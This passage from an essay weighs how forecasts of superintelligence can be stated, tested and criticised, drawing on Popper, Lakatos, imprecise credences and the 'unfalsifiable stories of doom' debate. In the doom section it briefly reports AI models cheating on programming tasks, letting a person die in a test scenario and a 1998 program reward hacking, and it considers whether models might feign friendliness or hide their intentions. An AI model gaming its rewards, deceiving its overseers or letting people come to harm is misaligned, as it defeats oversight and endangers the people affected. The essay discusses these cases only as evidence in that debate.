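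Claude did much worse in an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints. It put the chance of such a proof within 40 days at 0.05 per cent and called any figure above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". A forecast of 5 per cent would have given the actual outcome a hundred times as much probability.

AI systems forecast ordinary events very well. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill carries over to other kinds of question. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Skill on questions that have many precedents is therefore weak evidence of skill on unprecedented ones, for both people and machines.

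People can also overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann proof, a betting market's price for P versus NP being solved before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50. Mowshowitz thinks that 5 per cent was too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

### What both kinds of error imply

Forecasts that gave too early a date were mostly about human-level AI, while those that gave too late a date were mostly about test scores, revenue and theorems, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out. The early errors are a reason to distrust anyone's date for human-level AI, and the late ones are a reason to expect abilities that a computer can check to arrive sooner than most experts say. Both are reasons to give a wider range of dates. A forecaster who is 80 per cent sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2030 and 2045 is probably too sure, and might do better with 2027 to 2080.

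One of today's boldest forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), predicts that AI systems that do research better than a whole team of the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. The group changed its dates mainly because of METR's estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so the new dates and that estimate should not be counted as separate evidence. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligence itself may arrive as soon as 2027.

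In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, the news site Digg reported. By "Minimal AGI" he means a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, so his forecast is about human-level AI, not superintelligence. Legg has a stake in the answer, but he hasn't kept moving the date, since in a 2011 interview he gave 2028 as the year by which he thought the odds were even.

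Müller and Bostrom's respondents considered a similar starting point, so we can combine their medians with Legg's figure. The chance of superintelligence is then 0.65 × 0.10, or 6.5 per cent, by about 2030, and at least 0.65 × 0.75, or 49 per cent, by about 2058. The most cited authors' medians of 5 and 50 per cent would lower these to about 3 and 33 per cent. Anyone who thinks that AI is about to take over AI research would put the first figure much higher, so two people can accept Legg's 65 per cent and still disagree sharply about whether superintelligence is imminent.

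### Whether to use such probabilities at all

In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of this kind. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. Unprecedented AI outcomes have no past record and no agreed theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement, which nobody can test. They add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that an untestable estimate is not such a reason.

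In a 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. Telling which group was better calibrated would take hundreds of comparable events, and human extinction can happen at most once. The same problem affects forecasts about the arrival of superintelligence, though less severely, because forecasters can check their predictions about the steps towards it.

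The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose that preparations would cost $1 billion and would save $20 billion if superintelligence arrived by 2035. A minister who rejects them because the probability is unknown has acted as if it were below 5 per cent. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ignoring probabilities is neutral. But her refusal implies only that the probability is below 5 per cent, which could mean 4 per cent or 0.004 per cent, and it does not make the experts' figures more reliable.

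Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to decide which situations to plan for, instead of arguing about exact probabilities. Military planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how probable they are. This approach works well for cheap and flexible measures, but planners still have to judge which contingencies are plausible enough to be worth the effort.

### Ranges of credence

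A person who thinks that a single probability is too precise for her evidence, but that "unknown" is too vague, can use a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. She treats every probability in the range as compatible with her evidence and updates each one by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a planner's estimates for human-level AI by 2040 range from 20 per cent, roughly what LEAP's experts imply, to 70 per cent, a little above Legg's figure. If human-level AI arrives by then, she puts the chance of superintelligence by the same date at 10 to 60 per cent. Her range for superintelligence by 2040 is therefore 2 to 42 per cent. She should take a precaution that is worthwhile at any probability above 1 per cent and reject one that is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. If a precaution is worthwhile only above 10 per cent, she can't decide from her range alone and needs another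 rule, such as preferring the choice that is easier to reverse.

The middle of her range, 22 per cent, would hide this. Averaging can also produce a view that nobody holds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, and someone who averaged the two might prepare for neither.

Ranges have their own difficulties, because their ends need to be justified and new evidence can make them wider. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would widen the planner's range to between about 6 and 68 per cent.

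The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that people who use ranges of probability may turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers the planner two bets in turn. On the first, she wins $3 if there is no superintelligence by 2040 and loses $7 if there is, which is favourable if the probability of superintelligence is below 30 per cent. On the second, she loses $2 if there is none and wins $8 if there is, which is favourable if the probability is above 20 per cent. Together the bets pay her $1 whatever happens, and anyone with a single probability would accept at least one. But for each bet, her range includes probabilities that make it unfavourable, so she may refuse both. She can avoid this if she knows both offers are coming and considers them together, but governments rarely know what choices they will face next.

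## Standards for hypotheses that are hard to test

A forecaster's estimate that the chance of superintelligence by 2040 is between 2 and 42 per cent can be tested by waiting until 2040. Many claims about superintelligence are harder to test, and critics have called some of them unfalsifiable or matters of faith. Whether being hard to test is a good reason to reject a claim depends on why nobody can test it.

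### Untestable in principle, untestable now, and testable only by the event

A claim is untestable in principle if every possible observation would be equally likely whether the claim was true or false. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the example of the claim that the world began five minutes ago, with people who "remember" a past that never happened. The claim that a superintelligence already exists and hides perfectly is also untestable in principle.

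Other claims are untestable only for now. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists had no instrument sensitive enough to detect them until 2015. People know roughly how to test whether an emulated human brain would behave like a person, but they don't yet have the scanners and computers to emulate a brain.

A few claims can be tested only by the event they predict. Nothing that happens before Saturday's lottery draw is evidence about whether the first ball will be a 7. Some theories about AI are like this. Someone who thinks that machines will show nothing unusual until they cross a hidden threshold, and will then become superintelligent within days, expects to see exactly what a sceptic expects until the threshold is crossed.

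"Superintelligence will exist by 2050" could fall into the second or third group, depending on why someone believes it. If she believes it because AI systems keep getting more capable as developers give them more computing power, each new generation of systems tests her reason. If she believes it because of a hidden threshold, nothing tests her reason, so everything observed so far has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her credence should stay at her prior.

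### Popper and claims without a deadline

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. He admired Einstein's general relativity because astronomers could have refuted it in 1919 by finding that the Sun did not bend starlight. He complained that followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain anything. They could say that a man who pushed a child into the water and a man who jumped in to save the child were both overcoming feelings of inferiority, the first by proving that he dared to commit a crime and the second by proving that he dared to attempt a rescue.

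A claim's logical form affects how people can test it. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens proves it. "There is a white raven" is the other way round, since one white raven proves it and no number of black ones refutes it. Claims about superintelligence differ in the same way:

| Claim | Observation that would prove it | Observation that would refute it |
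|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will exist some day | A superintelligence | None |
| Superintelligence will exist by the end of 2040 | A superintelligence by then | No superintelligence by then |
| Superintelligence will never exist | None | A superintelligence |

Under Popper's falsifiability criterion, the claim that superintelligence will never exist is scientific, but the claim that it will exist some day is not. This doesn't show which claim is more likely to be true. Popper proposed the criterion to separate science from everything else, and he accepted that an unfalsifiable claim could be meaningful and true.

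His complaint was also about existence claims in isolation. "An element with 72 protons exists somewhere" is unfalsifiable on its own. But Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that the missing element would resemble zirconium, so the physicist Dirk Coster and the chemist George de Hevesy looked in zirconium ores and found it in 1923. Finding nothing there would have counted against Bohr's theory. A theory of how superintelligence will arise can likewise make the claim that it will arise some day testable, by predicting what should happen first.

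Even without such a theory, a claim that nobody can refute can still become less probable. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that superintelligence will exist some day. She gives 40 per cent to its arriving by 2060, 30 per cent to between 2060 and 2100, and 10 per cent to later dates. If there is none by 2060, her credence in "some day" should fall to 40/60, or 67 per cent. If there is none by 2100, it should fall to 10/30, or 33 per cent. This works only if she says in advance how her 80 per cent is spread over time, because otherwise she can move the dates back whenever one passes and stay at 80 per cent.

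### Lakatos and the prediction of new facts

Scientists often keep a theory that an observation seems to contradict, and they are sometimes right to. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In 1846, observers found Neptune within one degree of that spot. Le Verrier later proposed a second unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

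The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that people should judge a whole research programme over time, not a single theory at one moment. In a 1970 essay, he described a programme as having a hard core of ideas that its supporters will not give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they can change. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if the changes only account for known facts. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Its supporters had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrially developed society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained why afterwards.

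Bayes' rule shows why new predictions matter. Suppose one theory assigns a probability of 90 per cent to one of ten possible outcomes and splits the remaining 10 per cent equally among the other nine, while a vaguer theory assigns 10 per cent to each. If the predicted outcome occurs, it favours the more specific theory by 9 to 1, and any other outcome favours the vaguer one by the same ratio. Stretching a theory to fit every outcome therefore protects it from refutation but gives up most of the support it could have gained.

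The hard core of the programme behind most current forecasts of superintelligence is roughly that machines become generally intelligent by learning from more data with more computing power. The programme has made successful new predictions. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 also counts in the programme's favour, since people had named such a proof in advance as a sign. But these successes support the parts of the programme that produced them, and a correct prediction of loss is little evidence of whether machines will far exceed people at work that no computer can check.

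The same test applies to the sceptics' programme. Sceptics who predicted that AI would change employment and GDP only slowly have been right so far. Others, who said that language models merely repeat their training data, did not predict that the models would prove new theorems in 2026. If they now add a special explanation for each theorem, their programme is degenerating.

Lakatos set no deadline for a programme to recover, and critics complained that this made his test too weak to help anyone decide what to believe today. For example, in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks could not do some easy tasks, and most AI researchers turned to other methods. Anyone who had applied Lakatos's test in 1975 would probably have favoured those methods, although neural networks later proved more successful. The test is useful for judging a programme's record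 so far, but it can't reliably rule out a recovery.

### The charge of faith

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that people who expect superintelligence within a century believe in it on faith. They compare this belief with belief in the Christian miracles because both concern momentous events that nobody can now see and that lie outside the recent past and the immediate future. They do not think that superintelligence is supernatural, and they say it may still arrive, whatever people's reasons for believing in it.

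They accept two kinds of basis for believing in such an event:

- **Empiricist:** direct perception of the event or being itself, perhaps extended by valid deduction.
- **Rationalist:** a valid deductive argument with strong enough premises.

Premises can be graded on a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The midpoint is for "counterbalanced" claims, which a rational person would bet neither for nor against. The levels above it, in ascending order, are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. Strong rationalism requires premises that are certain, moderate rationalism requires evident ones, and weak rationalism requires only probable ones. Anyone who believes without meeting even the weak standard is a fideist.

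Bringsjord and colleagues then apply the scale to a version of Chalmers's argument: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to superintelligence. They accept that the argument is valid but say the first premise is neither certain nor beyond reasonable doubt, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. They say it isn't evident either, because in 2012 any sharp toddler used language far better than computers did, and no computer could write the simple programs that students write in introductory classes. They doubt that the premises are even probable, though they concede that their first reason for this "isn't much of an argument".

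Their second reason is that nobody has explained how AI+ would differ from human intelligence. They want an account of which functions each could compute, and they say they searched the literature and found none. Greater speed would not satisfy them. For example, they would not be impressed by aliens who could play perfect chess by running a known algorithm on very fast hardware.

Indirect evidence for superintelligence can't meet the empiricist standard, which requires perceiving the event itself, but neither can the evidence for any other forecast. Astronomers can't perceive next year's eclipse, yet their forecast counts as rationalist because they deduce it from well-supported laws and observations. Indirect evidence can support the case for superintelligence in the same way, by making a premise probable. For example, the physical evidence about the brain is a good reason to put the probability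 that human-level AI is possible well above 0.5. So someone who finds each premise of Chalmers's argument more likely than not meets the weak standard and is not a fideist.

That standard is a poor guide to what she should believe. It can be too lenient, because premises that are each probable may be unlikely to all be true. It can also be too strict, because several routes that will each probably fail can together make success likely. An argument from any one of those routes would still have an improbable premise. It is simpler to ask for a credence in the conclusion and the evidence for it.

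In a 2011 abstract with the same title as the 2012 chapter, Bringsjord and Bringsjord said that facts such as the toddler's superiority counted against the arrival of superintelligence. If so, the disappearance of those facts must count in its favour. AI systems now hold long conversations and write most of the leading AI companies' code. When the chapter came out, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge replied that automatic programming of the kind it described sounded achievable.

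Requiring a superintelligence to compute functions that humans cannot is too strict a standard. Given enough time, paper and patience, an average person could follow any algorithm that Einstein could, but Einstein was still the better physicist. By this standard, no person could be much more intelligent than another. A definition such as DeepMind's, which states what a machine must achieve and how quickly, is specific enough to test. Vinge suggested an easier target, a machine that could pass for human in conversation and was then run at a much higher speed. He called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected true superintelligence to involve much more.

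The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fideism as the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even hostile to it. The charge of fideism is therefore fair against anyone whose confidence in superintelligence would survive any evidence, but not against someone who can say what would make her less confident and who changes her mind when it happens. Danaher's comparison of Bostrom with defenders of belief in God concerned only the idea that a machine might hide its intentions.

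### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a more recent essay by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, criticises the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with alien preferences, which bear no simple relation to what their makers intended. The essay's standard of evidence is general, so it also applies to the separate question of whether superintelligence will exist.

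Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence from a superintelligence that does not exist yet, but that a prediction about one is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligences. They compare the book's method with theology, which also reasons at length about immensely powerful beings that nobody can observe. They contrast this with belief in a flat Earth, which at least comes from misinterpreting something people have seen.

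Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. Their six examples include models that cheated on programming tasks, models that chose to let a person die in an invented scenario, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are human, not alien; Hitler, for example, was a human being. They also point out that AI systems deal with millions of people every day and are rarely, if ever, caught plotting to kill everyone. The systems could be pretending to be friendly, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence, just as nobody should believe that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office is planning to poison everybody.

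The essay accuses the theory of alien preferences of predicting plots that people fail to find, which would mean it is testable and has done badly, and also of fitting whatever happens. These accusations are hard to reconcile, because the lack of plots can't count against a theory that fits any outcome. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the natural version of the theory failed and its defenders then retreated to one that nobody can test. That would be degeneration in Lakatos's sense, and they do accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining new evidence only after the fact.

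One reply is that the theory did predict something about earlier systems. The pseudonymous commentator S.K., who annotated the essay, says that present models already show alien drives. One version of ChatGPT, for instance, became obsessed with spirals, which few humans are. Grok was told only not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, and it responded by playing Hitler, which hardly any person would do. S.K. adds that the absence of takeover attempts is not surprising, because no existing model could survive without people or take over the world. This is sound, and it makes the absence of attempts weaker evidence against the theory. But the spirals support the theory less than S.K. suggests, unless someone can say beforehand which oddities would count as alien and which as human.

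Another reply rejects the demand. A commenter on a reprint of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that some behaviours may appear only in very capable systems, and that it is "silly" to answer a logical argument by saying that there is no empirical evidence. The commenter is right about some conclusions. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load that no one has ever put on it, but her calculation relies on the measured strength of steel. Logic alone can't supply such premises about the world, which need evidence from something that already exists.

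According to a third comment, researchers had seen AI systems exploit loopholes in their training before Yudkowsky's circle predicted it. In a 1998 experiment, a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Some people praise Yudkowsky's circle for the prediction, but a theory cannot earn credit in Lakatos's sense for predicting a fact that its supporters already knew.

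The standard is reasonable if "predicts something about earlier systems" includes evidence for the theory's premises. Forecasts based on steady improvement meet it, because people can check whether each new system improves as expected. Forecasts of a sudden leap with no earlier signs don't meet it, and neither does the rival view that present methods will stall at some point nobody has reached yet. Until that point, the rival view makes the same predictions as steady improvement, so the evidence so far can't favour one over the other. Each side needs to say where its expectations begin to differ from the other's. The earlier that point comes, the sooner evidence can help settle the disagreement.

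### Support from a lack of alternatives

Physicists have argued for decades about whether a theory can deserve trust before anyone has tested it. String theory holds that particles are tiny vibrating strings, which are probably far too small for any foreseeable accelerator to reveal. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher and former physicist Richard Dawid defends its supporters' confidence with three arguments:

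1. Physicists have searched hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found one.
2. Earlier theories in the same field that had no known alternatives, such as those in the standard model of particle physics, later passed their tests.
3. The theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain.

In 2015 Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger gave a Bayesian form to the first of these, the no-alternatives argument. Nobody knows how many other theories would satisfy the requirements. The fewer there are, the more likely the known theory is to be right, and the more likely a search for others is to fail. A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few alternatives, and so indirect evidence that the known theory is right.

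Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that the theory has few alternatives and a 70 per cent chance that it has many. The theory has an 80 per cent chance of being right if there are few and a 20 per cent chance if there are many, which makes 38 per cent overall. A thorough search would fail to find an alternative 90 per cent of the time if there were few and 30 per cent of the time if there were many. After such a failure, the chance that there are few rises from 30 to 56 per cent, and the chance that the theory is right rises from 38 to 54 per cent. But if hardly anyone had looked, the search might fail 95 per cent of the time with few alternatives and 90 per cent of the time with many. The chance that the theory is right would then rise only from 38 to 39 per cent.

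The argument gives no support to anyone who is certain that infinitely many alternatives exist. It is also weaker if the problem is so hard that researchers would miss the alternatives, so Dawid also relies on the second argument. If similar searches have found the right theory before, researchers can probably find alternatives when they exist.

Physicists' confidence in untested predictions has a mixed record. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and many were confident that it existed long before experimenters found it in 2012, because no other explanation of how particles get their mass worked as well. Many were also confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts, but it hasn't. In 2014 the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk warned in *Nature* that trusting theories because of their elegance or explanatory power would damage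 science. Dawid replies that such support is weaker than a successful test and doesn't replace one. Both views can be right, since evidence may justify working on a theory without justifying belief in it.

The no-alternatives argument does not transfer well to forecasts of superintelligence. It supports an explanatory theory by suggesting that few other explanations exist. A forecast doesn't explain anything, and alternatives to it are easy to find. For example, training data might run out, research might get too hard, or governments might stop the work.

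One premise of the argument that superintelligence is possible is that physical processes in the brain produce intelligent behaviour. People have looked for other explanations for centuries, but none of them, such as a nonphysical mind that moves the body, has led to successful predictions about which injuries or drugs will affect which abilities. This failed search supports the claim that superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't support any particular date for it.

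People sometimes make a similar argument about AI, saying that nobody can think of anything that would stop it. Even if that were true, Dawid's second argument would not support it, because technology forecasts that rely on the lack of visible obstacles have a mixed record. In the 1960s, Boeing expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance passenger travel, so it designed the 747 to be able to carry freight once they did. They never took over, and 747s are still flying years after Concorde, a supersonic airliner, made its last flight in 2003.

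### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument may give a probability for superintelligence, but the argument itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows from this for reports on possible disasters. When experts calculate a probability, they are giving the probability of the event if their argument is sound. With X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is:

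**P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)**

A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

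The same formula can lower a high estimate. Take an argument that gives superintelligence a probability of 95 per cent. If a reader thinks the argument is 60 per cent likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the probability at 10 per cent, her credence should be:

**0.95 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61**

An impossibility proof gives a probability of zero. If she thinks such a proof is 90 per cent likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the probability at 40 per cent, she is left with:

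**0 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04**

She can therefore find the proof very convincing and still give superintelligence a 4 per cent chance. To get down to 0.1 per cent, she would have to be 99.75 per cent sure that the proof was sound. A second proof would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If each proof had a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, there would be a 1 per cent chance that both were, and her estimate for superintelligence would fall to 0.4 per cent.

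People often forget the second half of the formula, the "otherwise" figure. It should be what the reader would believe without the argument, because a flaw in an argument does not make its conclusion false. In the first example, raising that figure from 10 to 50 per cent raises the result from 61 to 77 per cent. She should also check whether the 95 per cent already allows for mistakes in the argument, because if it does, she would be counting the same doubt twice.

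Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as it did in 1954, when the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

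This division is useful for judging mathematical arguments about AI. A computer can now check every step of many proofs, which almost removes mistakes in the calculation but not those in the theory or the model. The gap that Guerzhoy found in van Rooij and colleagues' argument was in the model, which required an imaginary engineer to learn from any data at all and not just from human behaviour. If someone gives the theory a 0.95 probability of being right, the model 0.3 and the calculation 0.95, the argument has a 27 per cent chance of being sound. A perfect check of the calculation would raise this only to 28.5 per cent.

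Long arguments are also risky, even when every step looks safe. Ord and colleagues discuss a safety study of a particle accelerator that took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, more than a million times the risk it calculated. After the accelerator had been running for five years, others found that the study had overlooked a selection effect, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

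*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts that have to weigh such studies. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on such experiments. A number that small follows from the physicists' assumptions and doesn't account for the chance that they made a mistake.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel out. They add that even if their own argument has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion probability in their example should still rise to about one in ten million. A probability very close to 0 or 1 requires an argument that is almost certainly sound, and no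 argument about superintelligence meets that standard.

### What a well-stated claim should specify

A person who says that superintelligence "could come soon" can never be wrong. She could turn this into a claim that others can test by filling in a list like this one:

| What to specify | Sample claim |
|---|---|
| What counts | One AI system that clearly outperforms the best human specialists at 45 or more of 50 kinds of work, chosen in 2027 and including novels, legal argument and business strategy |
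| Who decides | A panel named in advance |
| Deadline | The end of 2040 |
| Credence | 25 per cent, after allowing for wars, bans and mistakes in her reasoning |
| Main reason | Skill at work that computers can check will carry over to work that they can't |
| Early test | By the end of 2029, an AI system designs evaluations that METR's staff want to use |
| How likely the system is to pass | 90 per cent if the claim is true, 50 per cent if it is false |

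Her credence should rise from 25 to about 38 per cent if an AI system passes the early test, and fall to about 6 per cent if none does. Because she has written these numbers down, she can't dismiss a failure in 2030 without admitting that she has changed her mind about one of them.
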